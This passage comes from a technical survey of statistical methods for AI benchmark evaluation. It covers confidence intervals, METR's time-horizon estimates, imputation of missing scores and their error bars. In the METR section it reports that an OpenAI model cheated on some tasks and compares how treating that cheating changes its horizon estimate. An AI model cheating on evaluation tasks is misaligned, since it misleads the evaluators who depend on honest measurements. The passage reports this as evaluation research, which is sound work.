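With p = 0.1 and r = 0.63, the interval is 20% narrower. In the example, its 95% half-width would fall from 9.0 to 7.2 points. With p = 0.5 and the same correlation, it would be only 11% narrower, because fewer scores are missing and the predictions add less information.

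Fisch and colleagues tested CollabEval on five collections covering instruction following, multiple-choice questions, question answering with evidence, translation and software repair. They ran 10,000 trials per setting, each time resampling the prompts and checking whether the nominal 90% interval contained the average score on the full collection. Coverage was close to 90%, and with small values of p the intervals for a single model were over 20% narrower on average than standard ones. That reduction corresponds to a correlation of at least about 0.6 in the formula above. Running two new models on the same prompts helped in estimating the difference between them.

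Averaging the filled-in scores directly, without the correction, made the intervals unreliable. CollabEval's coverage, by contrast, remained stable when the researchers varied the number and choice of older models. CollabEval has this advantage over the accuracy surface because it uses a random sample of the new model's own scores. The accuracy surface has no such check, and its estimates for thin combinations depend on the kernel. CollabEval's guarantee does not hold if an evaluator runs only the cheapest prompts, because those are not a random sample.

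However, a small share of prompts can still be a large number. In the multiple-choice collection, 10% is over 1,400 questions. CollabEval's intervals use the same normal approximation as the standard one, and their guarantee holds only as the number of scored prompts grows. If a new model gets all ten of its prompts right, its scores don't vary, so their estimated correlation with the predictions is zero and λ is zero too. The interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%, as the standard one does. A Wilson or flat-prior interval is therefore safer for tests with only ten or twenty questions.

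### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, combines results from tasks of very different difficulty into one number. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation as a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of the human time. One can write the fitted curve as

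probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR runs each agent six times on every task, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Results from the same task are correlated, like answers to questions about the same passage, so the repeated runs provide less information than their number suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was one half, six runs of one task provide only as much information as about 1.4 runs on different tasks.

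Long tasks are also scarce. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If the results on those five were as consistent as GPT-5's on shorter tasks, 30 runs would give about as much information as seven independent runs. METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

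When few tasks are near the horizon, the estimate depends heavily on how steep the curve is at shorter task lengths. If an agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% at 8 hours with a slope of b = 1 and at 9.3 hours with b = 0.9, so a curve that is 10% less steep gives a 17% longer horizon. If the agent succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks, the horizon is 2 hours whatever the value of b.

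In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a penalty in the fitting procedure that usually pulls the curve's steepness towards zero. The correction lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The mistake may have had this effect because too strong a penalty flattens the curve, which would lengthen the horizons of the strongest agents most, since they succeed on most of the tasks. METR's intervals come from a bootstrap, which misses a mistake like this one because all the refits share it.

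### How the treatment of cheating changes the estimate

In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had cheated on some of the tasks. METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the horizon with these attempts discarded and with them counted as successes. The following table compares the results with those for Claude Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model that METR tested on an older, smaller set of tasks. The last two columns show the estimate divided by the lower limit and the upper limit divided by the estimate.

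| Model and scoring | Estimate | Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 2.2 times smaller | 2.2 times larger |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 times smaller | 3.4 times larger |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2.3 times smaller | 3.5 times larger |
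| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5.5 times smaller | 160 times larger |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | | |

The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max extends by the same factor in both directions, as expected for an estimate well within the range of the tasks. For the newer models it extends much further upwards, because successes on shorter tasks limit how short the horizon can be, but there are too few long tasks to limit how long it can be. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Readers can learn little about the model from such a wide interval, but its width does reflect how little data remained.

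The interval of 5 to 40 hours gives no such warning. It excludes both other estimates for the same model, although the three differ only in how METR treated cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the agent could not have completed the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the agent didn't do. Discarding the attempts assumes the agent would have done about as well on them as on comparable tasks where it didn't cheat. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. A reader who needs a single range should probably take 5 hours as the lower end and leave the upper end open, because resampling tasks can't show which scoring rule is right.

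As of October 2026, METR appears to have published no time horizon since the one for Claude Mythos Preview in May. The early September version of its page has no later entry.

The intervals also treat the human times as known. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of hired professionals' times on successful attempts, and for some it uses expert estimates. METR thinks these times are probably too long, because the professionals had less background knowledge of each task than people who do such work every day. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, the horizon and both ends of its interval would also be twice as high as they should be, and the bootstrap would not reveal the error.

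## Filling in missing benchmark scores

A new model often has no score on the benchmark of interest. *Imputation* estimates the missing score from the model's scores on other benchmarks and the scores of older models that took both the target benchmark and the others. CollabEval could correct its predictions with a random sample of the new model's own answers. For an empty cell in a score matrix, there is no such sample, so the estimate is only as good as the imputation method.

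### The BenchPress matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built their predictor, BenchPress, on public scores. They started with the release posts and technical reports of a few recent models, added every competitor mentioned there, and continued until they found no new models. They filled some of the gaps from public leaderboards. By May 2026 they had 4,493 scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, filling 7.6% of the model-by-benchmark table.

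They then merged near-duplicates, such as one model at several reasoning settings, because a method could otherwise copy one row into another and look more accurate than it is. They kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells. There are on average 31 scores per model and 20 per benchmark.

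The filter affects the reported accuracy. The BenchPress predictor's median error is 4.92 points with no minimum number of scores, 4.63 with the chosen filter, and 3.83 with a stricter filter that leaves 53 models and 53 benchmarks. For a model with only a few public scores, the error is likely to be closer to 4.92 points.

The matrix has become sparser as it has grown. The August 2026 update has 283 models and 712 benchmarks before filtering, but its 8,713 scores fill only 4.3% of the cells. In three months, the number of cells more than tripled while the number of scores less than doubled.

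### How close the matrix is to rank 2

Suppose two numbers described each model and two described each benchmark, and a model's score on a benchmark, minus that benchmark's average, equalled the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. The matrix of centred scores would then have rank 2, and a few of a model's scores would determine the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue from two kinds of evidence that their matrix is approximately rank 2.

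The researchers first tested how well each rank predicted known scores. They hid some of these scores and filled them in with Soft-Impute, which puts provisional values in the empty cells, finds the closest matrix of a chosen rank, copies its values into the empty cells and repeats. Rank 2 gave the lowest error on the hidden scores. In a stricter test, they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best on logit-transformed scores, but ranks 1 to 3 did about equally well on the raw scores.

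This shows which rank predicts best with the available data, which can be lower than the number of abilities that matter. Each extra rank adds 217 numbers to estimate, one per model and one per benchmark, from at most 2,604 scores. Including a real third factor could therefore make predictions worse if there is too little data to estimate it.

The second kind of evidence comes from blocks of the matrix with no empty cells. In each block, the researchers measured the share of variance among models that the leading principal components explain.

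| Benchmarks in the block | Models with all of those scores | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

The percentages are high, but the block with the most benchmarks covers 13 of the 133 and has only six models. After centring, six models can vary in at most five directions, and pure noise of equal variance would put about 65% of the variance in the first two. The blocks are therefore decent evidence for one dominant factor, but they provide little evidence on whether two factors suffice for all 133 benchmarks.

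Some other score matrices need more principal components. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, counted how many explain 90% of the variance in three collections of public scores. Two were enough for the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A collection of text-embedding tasks needed six, and a mixed matrix of 118 models and 114 benchmarks, pooled from nine leaderboards, needed eight. Of the three, the mixed matrix is the most similar to the one used for BenchPress.

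The first BenchPress factor ranks models by general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign. Zeng and Papailiopoulos computed it from the filled-in matrix, and the filling-in could have created this pattern. But 131 of the 133 benchmarks also correlate positively with the factor in the reported scores alone. The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and web-search tasks.

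### Averages, neighbours and regressions

The simplest methods need no factors. Let x(m, b) be the score of model m on benchmark b, rescaled so that each benchmark has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the models tested on it. The *column mean* fills every empty cell with the benchmark's average, which is 0 on this scale. It uses no information about the model, so any useful method has to beat it.

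*Nearest neighbours* comes in two versions. One finds the k models closest to model m and averages their scores on benchmark b. The distance between two models is the root mean square difference between their scores on the benchmarks both have taken, with at least three in common. The other version uses the k benchmarks most correlated with b and averages the model's own scores on them:

estimate = Σ r(b, c) x(m, c) / Σ r(b, c)

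Here r(b, c) is the correlation between benchmarks b and c, and the sums run over the neighbouring benchmarks c for which the model has a score. This formula uses correlations only as relative weights, so weakly correlated neighbours produce estimates that are too extreme. For example, if the only neighbour has a correlation of 0.5 with b and the model scored 2 on it, the estimate is 2, whereas a regression would predict 0.5 × 2 = 1.

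*Regression from correlated benchmarks* corrects this by fitting a straight line for each neighbour c that predicts b from c, using the models with scores on both. It then averages the predictions, weighting each line by its R², the share of variance it explains. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used separate lines because two benchmarks often have only 5 to 12 models in common, too few to fit one equation with several predictors. They required at least five shared models per line, and the method leaves a cell empty if no line qualifies. Another version predicts one model's scores from those of similar models.

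### The Gaussian conditional mean

Smola uses all of a model's known scores at once, with the conditional-mean formula for benchmark scores from the section on Gaussian processes. On the rescaled scores it becomes

estimate = gᵀ (C + 0.01 I)⁻¹ z

The column z holds the model's known scores, C holds the correlations between the benchmarks with known scores, and g holds their correlations with the missing one. The 0.01 on the diagonal keeps the inverse stable when two benchmarks are nearly identical. Unlike the separate lines, this formula accounts for overlap between the known benchmarks.

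Smola notes that the estimate doesn't require scores to be normally distributed, and tests reject normality for most benchmarks. If the correlations are correct, the formula without the small diagonal term is the linear predictor with the lowest expected squared error for any distribution. This justifies the estimate, but a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations still assumes a normal distribution.

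The difficulty is estimating the correlations from an incomplete table. One can compute each correlation from the models that took both benchmarks, but different cells of the correlation matrix then come from different models and may contradict one another. For sparse matrices Smola uses *expectation maximisation* (EM), which alternates between filling in the scores and re-estimating the correlations:

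1. Start with a guess for the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the benchmarks.
2. For each model, fill the empty cells with their conditional means given the model's known scores. Also compute the conditional covariance V of those cells, with zeros for the known scores.
3. Set μ to the average of the filled-in rows. Set Σ to the average, over models, of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ + V, where x is the model's filled-in row.
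4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until μ and Σ stop changing.

The filled-in values lie exactly on the regression surface, without the scatter of real scores, so leaving out the term V would make each round overstate the correlations between benchmarks. No round of EM lowers the likelihood of the known scores, but EM assumes that scores are missing at random, which Smola considers unlikely here.

EM can't supply information that the table lacks. The 133 benchmarks form 8,778 pairs, each with its own correlation, but the table contains only 2,604 scores.

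### Low-rank completion

BenchPress needs far fewer numbers because it assumes rank 2. It first applies the logit transform, log(s/(100 − s)), to each percentage score s. Equal steps on this scale are smaller in percentage points near 0 and 100. A step of 0.5 raises a score of 50 to 62, but a score of 95 only to 97. This suits benchmarks where the best models score close together near the top. BenchPress then rescales the transformed scores on each benchmark to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

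The paper's formula has a global level, a model offset, a benchmark offset and a rank-2 term. After rescaling, the global level and the benchmark offsets are zero, so the prediction simplifies to

estimate = a(m) + u(m) · v(b)

where a(m) is the average of the model's known rescaled scores, and u(m) and v(b) are pairs of numbers for the model and the benchmark. The dot means multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the two products.

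*Alternating least squares* (ALS) finds these pairs. Choosing u and v together is a hard problem, but if v is fixed, each u(m) is the answer to a small ridge regression:

u(m) = (Σ v(b) v(b)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ v(b) (x(m, b) − a(m))

The sums cover the benchmarks for which the model has scores. The next step holds u fixed and solves for each v(b) in the same way, and the two steps alternate until the fit stops changing. The penalty λ, which is 0.1 in BenchPress, keeps u and v small when a model or benchmark has few scores. Different random starts can give different answers, so BenchPress averages the answers from ten starts and then reverses the rescaling and the logit.

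*Probabilistic matrix factorisation* derives nearly the same calculation by giving every entry of u and v a normal prior with variance σ². It assumes that each score equals u(m) · v(b) plus normal noise with variance τ². The most probable u and v then minimise the squared error plus the same penalty, with λ = τ²/σ². The version that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested has no model offset and returns only these most probable values, so it provides no error bar.

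The probabilistic version also shows how ALS relates to Smola's method. If v is known, one model's scores are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance between benchmarks b and c is σ² v(b) · v(c), plus τ² when b and c are the same. Ridge regression then fills in a row with exactly the Gaussian conditional mean under this covariance. Two numbers per benchmark, 266 in all, replace the 8,778 correlations. This makes much better use of sparse data if the scores are close to rank 2, but the rank-2 model cannot represent a correlation between two benchmarks that the two factors don't explain.

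### A small table worked by hand

In this invented table, model S has no score on benchmark C. The logit of each score, rounded, is in brackets.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% (−1) | 12% (−2) | 27% (−1) |
| Q | 50% (0) | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |
| R | 50% (0) | 73% (1) | 73% (1) |
| S | 73% (1) | 73% (1) | ? |

The logits in each column already average zero. To keep the arithmetic short, we use rank 1, leave out the model offsets and the division by the standard deviation, and set λ to 0.1. Each model and each benchmark then has one number.

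The calculation starts with v = 1 for every benchmark. Each model's ridge estimate is the sum of v times its logits, divided by 0.1 plus the sum of v². Model P gets (−1 − 2 − 1)/3.1 = −1.29, Q gets 0 and R gets 2/3.1 = 0.65. S has only two scores, so it gets 2/2.1 = 0.95.

We now hold these numbers fixed and solve for each benchmark's number. Benchmark C has scores from P, Q and R, so its number is (1.29 + 0.65)/(1.29² + 0.65² + 0.1) = 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.73 for A and 1.35 for B. The first estimate for the empty cell is 0.95 × 0.89 = 0.85 on the logit scale, or 70%. Further rounds lower it to 0.72, or 67%.

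Other methods fill the same cell very differently:

| Method | Estimate for S on C |
|---|---|
| Column mean | 50% |
| Score of the nearest model, R | 73% |
| Separate regressions on A and B, weighted by R² | 80% |
| One regression on A and B together | 50% |
| Rank-1 ALS | 67% |

The joint regression does badly because three models determine its three coefficients exactly. It fits P, Q and R perfectly with a weight of −1 on A and +1 on B, so a better score on A lowers the prediction for C. The Gaussian conditional mean gives the same 50% if its means and covariances come from this table and nothing is added to the covariance matrix's diagonal. The negative weight would probably disappear with thousands of models. The separate regressions avoid it, but BenchPress's version would leave the cell empty under the five-model rule.

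### Pretrained imputers

One can train a neural network to fill in tables instead of choosing a formula. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes MatrixFormer, a transformer with 78 million parameters trained on more than a million synthetic matrices. Most are products of random factors, with ranks from 1 to 160 and with the leading factors dominating to different degrees. The researchers hid entries at random or in patterns that could depend on the values themselves, and trained the network to predict the hidden entries.

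To fill in a real table, the network represents each cell as a vector, using a special learned vector for empty cells. Each of its eight blocks updates every cell's vector using the other cells in its row, then the other cells in its column. The network then outputs a probability distribution for each empty cell, and the mean of that distribution is the estimate. The weights stay fixed while the network fills in the table, so the new table affects the result only as input. The choice of synthetic matrices determines the prior, which is harder to inspect this way than when it is expressed as a kernel or a rank.

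Saha and colleagues leave the evaluation of MatrixFormer's predicted distributions to future work, so the current evidence covers its estimates but not its error bars.

### Comparing the methods

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested twelve imputation methods with seven ways of transforming the scores. For each model they hid half of the known scores and predicted them, and repeated this with different random choices until each combination had made about 20,000 predictions. These are three of the best combinations:

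| Method | Transform | Hidden cells predicted | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS, rank 2 | Logit | 100% | 4.63 points |
| Regression from correlated benchmarks | Probit | 84% | 4.64 points |
| Regression from correlated models | Probit | 74% | 4.66 points |

The probit transform is similar to the logit but uses the normal distribution. Differences of a few hundredths of a point are too small to matter. The regressions leave 16% and 26% of the cells empty because those cells lack enough correlated data, and they are probably harder than average to predict. ALS matches the regressions' error and also predicts these cells, so it seems the better default.

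Changing the testing software can also shift a score by at least as much as the 4.6-point error, and no imputation method can predict which software a laboratory will use unless it can be inferred from the other scores.

The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to predict each hidden score, showing it the five models whose scores correlated most strongly with the target model's. Its median error was 3.50 points when the names of models and benchmarks were visible and 4.70, about the same as BenchPress's, when they were hidden. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5's training data included general information about the models, such as which ones are good at coding, or because it included the published scores themselves. The experiment can't separate these explanations. GPT-5.5 could not have memorized the scores of a model released after its training data end, so its median error on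 such models would probably be higher than 3.50.

Smola's tests favour the Gaussian formula over more flexible predictors. Low-rank completion was not significantly better, the logit transform brought no benefit with the selection rules he recommends, and TabImpute, an earlier pretrained imputer from the research group behind MatrixFormer, was far worse. The Gaussian predictor works very well with dense data. On MMLU, it used scores on five subjects to predict the other 52 with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the older models' average.

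The same method failed on an older BenchPress snapshot with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Smola used the estimated correlations to choose the five benchmarks that should have predicted best. If those correlations had been exact, R² would have been 0.756. The actual R² was −0.085, slightly worse than predicting the average. The snapshot has about 1,375 scores for estimating 1,176 correlations, so the estimates were mostly noise.

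This is compatible with the 4.6-point error that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report on a later version of the same data. Their predictor used about half of each model's scores, roughly 15 on average, while Smola's used at most five and often fewer, because a model may lack scores on some of the chosen benchmarks. The measures also differ. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can lower it sharply without affecting a median.

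Saha and colleagues tested MatrixFormer against Smola's Gaussian predictor on four of his matrices. They revealed each held-out model's scores on up to 15 chosen benchmarks and measured the root mean square error of the predictions for the rest, in units of each benchmark's standard deviation.

| Matrix | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | Gaussian | MatrixFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.271 | 0.290 |
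| Text-embedding tasks | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.401 | 0.405 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.717 | 0.608 |
| BenchPress snapshot | 83 × 49 | 34% | 1.179 | 0.907 |

So Smola's conclusion about flexible imputers holds on the dense matrices but not on the two sparse ones. On the BenchPress snapshot, the Gaussian predictor was again about as bad as predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer reduced the error by 23%, but the remaining error of 0.907 standard deviations leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

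The result on the pooled leaderboards is less impressive than it looks because about two thirds of the difference in error came from a single unusual score. The researchers divided the models into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. In one group, a revealed benchmark had only two scores among the other models, and one held-out model's score was 15 standard deviations above their average. The Gaussian formula used this score without adjustment and produced very large errors. Without that group, the errors are 0.637 and 0.602. A practical version of the Gaussian method should ignore benchmarks with so few scores.

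Saha and colleagues did not include the BenchPress predictor in this comparison, so it is unclear whether MatrixFormer would beat logit ALS on the kind of sparse matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos designed logit ALS for.

### What a median error hides

A median absolute error of 4.6 points means that half of the predictions miss by more than 4.6 points, but it doesn't measure how much more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose medians because a few large misses would dominate the average error. Medians are reasonable for describing a typical prediction, but someone who plans to skip a benchmark also needs to know how common large misses are.

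The following calculation compares two made-up error distributions with the same median. One is normal, and the other is a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails.

| | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Exceeded by 10% of errors | 11.2 | 16.5 |
| Exceeded by 1% of errors | 17.6 | 56 |
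| Share of errors above 20 points | 0.3% | 7% |

The filtered BenchPress matrix has 8,568 empty cells. If the errors were normal, about 30 of the filled-in scores would be wrong by more than 20 points. If they followed the heavy-tailed distribution, about 600 would be. The true distribution may match neither, but the published median is equally compatible with both.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked how often two models on the same benchmark were ranked correctly when at least one of their scores was a prediction. On the typical benchmark, 83.8% of pairs without a tie were in the right order, and 92.1% were when the true scores differed by at least five points. Someone who uses filled-in scores to choose between two models would therefore still pick the worse one about 8% of the time when the gap is five points or more.

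The typical error for a single model also varies about fortyfold across the 84 models, so the overall median can greatly overstate the error for one model and greatly understate it for another.

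## Error bars for filled-in scores, and choosing the next benchmark to run

Typical prediction error varies so much between models that each filled-in score needs its own error bar. Researchers can get one from the variance formula for the Gaussian estimate, from random sampling of a factor model, or from a second model trained to predict the size of the errors. Error bars can also help researchers decide which benchmark to run next, although the benchmark with the most uncertain score is often a poor choice.

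### The variance that known scores leave

The section on Gaussian processes gave the variance of a missing score in points. If each benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the formula becomes

residual variance = 1 − gᵀ C⁻¹ g

As before, C holds the correlations among the benchmarks with known scores, and g holds their correlations with the missing one. If one known benchmark correlates at 0.9 with the missing one, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, a standard deviation of 0.44. The benefit of a second known benchmark depends on its correlation with the first.

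| Second benchmark's correlation with the missing one | Its correlation with the first | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No second benchmark | | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

Adding a near-duplicate of the first benchmark hardly reduces the uncertainty, and even an unlimited number of them would leave a standard deviation of 0.38. The benchmark in the last row is a much weaker predictor of the missing score on its own, but adding it reduces the uncertainty far more because most of its information is new.

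The correlations are calculated from reported scores, and noise in those scores weakens the correlations. The resulting interval is therefore for a reported score, not for the model's underlying ability.

Two models tested on the same benchmarks get the same error bars for their filled-in scores, whatever their observed scores. This is questionable for percentage scores, which have less room to vary near 100. Working on the logit scale helps, because an error bar of a given width on that scale covers fewer percentage points near 100.

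With dense data, the stated variance can be accurate on average. Given scores on five subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, Smola's estimated correlations implied an average residual variance of 0.079 for the other 52, and the actual mean squared error for new models was 0.080. With sparse data, the estimated correlations can be far off, as the next section discusses.

### Sampling the factors

The probabilistic matrix factorisation in the previous section gave only the most probable factors, u(m) for each model and v(b) for each benchmark, without error bars. The full posterior would provide them, but it has no simple formula, because both sets of factors are unknown and the product of two uncertain quantities is not normal.

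*Markov chain Monte Carlo* gets around this by moving randomly through possible values of u and v, spending time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each draw of u and v gives a complete score table. For a missing score, the average over draws is the estimate and the standard deviation is its uncertainty. Rotating all the u and v vectors together doesn't change any product, so only the predicted scores, not the individual numbers in the vectors, have a fixed meaning from draw to draw.

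In *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models that take both images and text. They evaluated 108 models on 176 datasets from 36 benchmarks, hid part of the table and predicted the hidden scores. They tuned the sampler for 500 steps, then kept 100 draws. For accuracy scores, the root mean square error was about 7 points with 20% of the table hidden and 16 points with 90% hidden. With more than 90% hidden, the method could do worse than predicting from average scores alone.

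Learning the variances of the priors instead of fixing them helped with sparse tables, but made almost no difference when data was plentiful. Adding facts about each model, such as its size and which image-processing network it uses, also helped with sparse tables, because the estimates for a model with few scores could then use the scores of similar models.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainties could help choose which evaluations to run next. They started with 20% of the scores, kept 20% for testing, and put the other 60% in a hidden pool. In each round, they revealed the pool scores with the largest standard deviations and ran the sampler again. Over ten repetitions, this reduced the error on the test scores faster than revealing scores at random, especially while the added scores were less than 30% of the table. The standard deviations also correlated with the actual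 errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran each model on a random 10% of a benchmark's questions and combined the result with the factor model's prediction, giving the prediction more weight where its standard deviation was small.

| Estimate of accuracy | Root mean square error |
|---|---|
| 10% of the questions only | 15.2 points |
| Factor model only | 7.4 points |
| Simple average of the two | 8.5 points |
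| Combination weighted by uncertainty | 6.9 points |

The simple average was worse than the factor model alone, while the weighted combination was better than either source. So the standard deviations helped identify which predictions to trust. But standard deviations can rank predictions correctly by reliability and still be too large or too small, as the first section explained.

The spread of u · v across these draws reflects only uncertainty about the factors, so an interval for a reported score must also include the noise variance. With 100 draws, only two or three lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, so the ends are unstable. More draws make the ends more stable but take more computing time.

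### Learning where the predictor fails

Zeng and Papailiopoulos took a more empirical approach for BenchPress. They first tested 16 possible influences on its prediction error, seven concerning the benchmark and nine concerning the model. For fixed traits, such as a model's size, they checked whether ranking by the trait matched ranking by error. To test the effect of the amount of supporting data, they removed some and measured how the errors changed. For example, they hid every benchmark whose correlation with the target was at least 0.85.

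They counted an influence as established only if its p-value was below 0.01 for both the absolute error in points and the percentage error.

| | Established influence | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Spread of scores across models; number of known scores; presence of a strongly correlated benchmark | Fit to the rank-2 pattern; difficulty; number of models shared with the closest benchmark; presence of benchmarks in the same category |
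| Model | Whether it is a reasoning model; its typical score; number of known scores; presence of a strongly correlated model; recent models in the training data | Size; fit to the rank-2 pattern; number of benchmarks shared with the closest model; presence of models from the same provider |

Predictions were better for benchmarks and models with many known scores, and worse for benchmarks on which models differ widely. Reasoning models and high-scoring models were easier to predict. One passage of the paper describes a model's typical score as not significant on both measures, but the reported p-values are both below 0.001.

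Hiding all the other benchmarks in the same category made no clear difference, so a mathematics benchmark can be predicted without other mathematics benchmarks. This fits the earlier finding that one general factor dominates the matrix. However, a p-value above 0.01 doesn't rule out an effect. For example, hiding a provider's other models gave a p-value of 0.011 for percentage error, just above the threshold.

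The researchers then trained small models to predict how far off BenchPress would be on each hidden score. These *risk scores* use two kinds of information, and neither requires running the benchmark:

- **Disagreement.** Several imputation methods, and BenchPress with slightly different penalties, predict the same cell. The inputs measure how widely these predictions vary and how far BenchPress's own prediction is from their median.
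- **Data support.** The inputs include the number of known scores for the benchmark and the model, their typical scores, how much scores on the benchmark vary, and the strongest correlations with other benchmarks and models.

Like the bootstrap, disagreement alone can miss shared errors, but the data-support inputs can catch some of them. A risk score that used both kinds of information worked better than either kind alone. Sorting the hidden cells by this combined score gave the following errors:

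| Cells kept | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| Safest 20% | 1.83 points |
| Safest 40% | 2.51 points |
| Safest 60% | 3.10 points |
| All | 4.6 points |

This is a useful way to decide which predictions need checking, but a small error in points does not always mean a prediction is useful for comparing models. If models' scores on a benchmark differ by only two or three points, predicting the average for every model gives a small error without distinguishing better models from worse ones. The risk score tends to rate such benchmarks as safe, because it predicts errors in points and uses score spread as an input. Someone choosing between models should divide the predicted error by the benchmark's standard deviation across models before deciding that a prediction is good enough.

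An uncalibrated risk score also provides only a ranking. Zeng and Papailiopoulos convert theirs into 90% prediction intervals with conformal prediction, which a later section explains. They describe this reliability estimate as an add-on and say that better-grounded uncertainty estimates are still needed.

### Carrying the uncertainty into averages and rankings

Readers often want a model's average over many benchmarks or its position in a ranking, not one filled-in score. If they insert the best estimates into the table and proceed as if every score were a measurement, the result will look too certain. *Multiple imputation*, which the statistician Donald Rubin developed for surveys with missing answers, avoids this:

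1. Draw a plausible value for every missing score from its distribution given the known scores.
2. Compute the average, and its variance, as if the completed table contained only measurements.
3. Repeat with new draws until there are M completed tables.
4. Use the mean of the M averages as the estimate, and combine the variances with Rubin's formula.

total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) B

W is the *within-variance*, the average of the M variances from step 2. It covers uncertainty that would remain even if the table were full, such as that from the limited number of questions in each benchmark. B is the *between-variance*, the variance of the M averages around their mean, and it measures the uncertainty due to the missing scores. The term B/M accounts for the small number of imputations.

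Suppose five completed tables give a model averages of 57, 62, 63, 63 and 65, each with a variance of 4. The mean is 62, W is 4 and B is 9. The total variance is 4 + 1.2 × 9 = 14.8, so the standard deviation is 3.85. Treating the filled-in values as measured would give a standard deviation of 2 and a 95% interval of 58 to 66. The correct interval is about 53 to 71, which also allows for B being estimated from only five tables.

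Step 1 must use random draws. Using the best estimates all five times would give five identical averages, so B would be zero and the formula would return the overconfident answer. The draws must also reflect correlations between the errors, because if we overestimate a model's general ability, we will probably overestimate many of its missing scores at once. If ten missing scores each have a standard deviation of 5 points, their average has a standard deviation of 1.6 points when the errors are independent, but 3.7 when each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

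Only two of the three kinds of error bar meet this requirement on their own. The Gaussian method gives a covariance for every pair of missing scores, and each draw from a factor model, with noise added, is a completed table. A risk score predicts the size of each error but not whether errors in different cells tend to have the same sign, so it can't provide an error bar for an average on its own.

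The Gaussian draws still leave out uncertainty about the correlations. Resampling the older models and re-estimating the correlations before each imputation would include some of it. Factor sampling does something similar automatically, because u and v change from draw to draw. The ten solutions that BenchPress averages differ only in their random starting points, so their spread measures how much the answer depends on the starting point and can't substitute for these draws.

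For a ranking, we can count how often one model beats another across the completed tables. In the earlier example, the estimate for a missing score was 73.5 with a standard deviation of 4.4. If another model has a measured score of 70, the first model scores higher in about 79% of the tables. A single table filled with best estimates would rank it higher without showing the 21% chance that the order is wrong. Five completed tables can only give percentages in steps of 20 percentage points, so rankings need hundreds of tables.

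### Why the most uncertain benchmark can be a poor choice

Engineers have long faced a similar choice when placing a small number of sensors. For example, they model temperature across a building as a Gaussian process, then choose the locations where readings would be most informative. If the hyperparameters are fixed, the posterior variance does not depend on the readings, so they can choose all the locations before installing any sensors. Smola treats benchmarks as the sensors and uses correlations from older models in place of a kernel. He compares four criteria for selecting benchmarks, adding them one at a time under each criterion.

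*Entropy* measures how uncertain the selected scores are jointly. For Gaussian variables, maximising it one step at a time means adding the benchmark with the largest residual variance, which is the one the current selection predicts worst.

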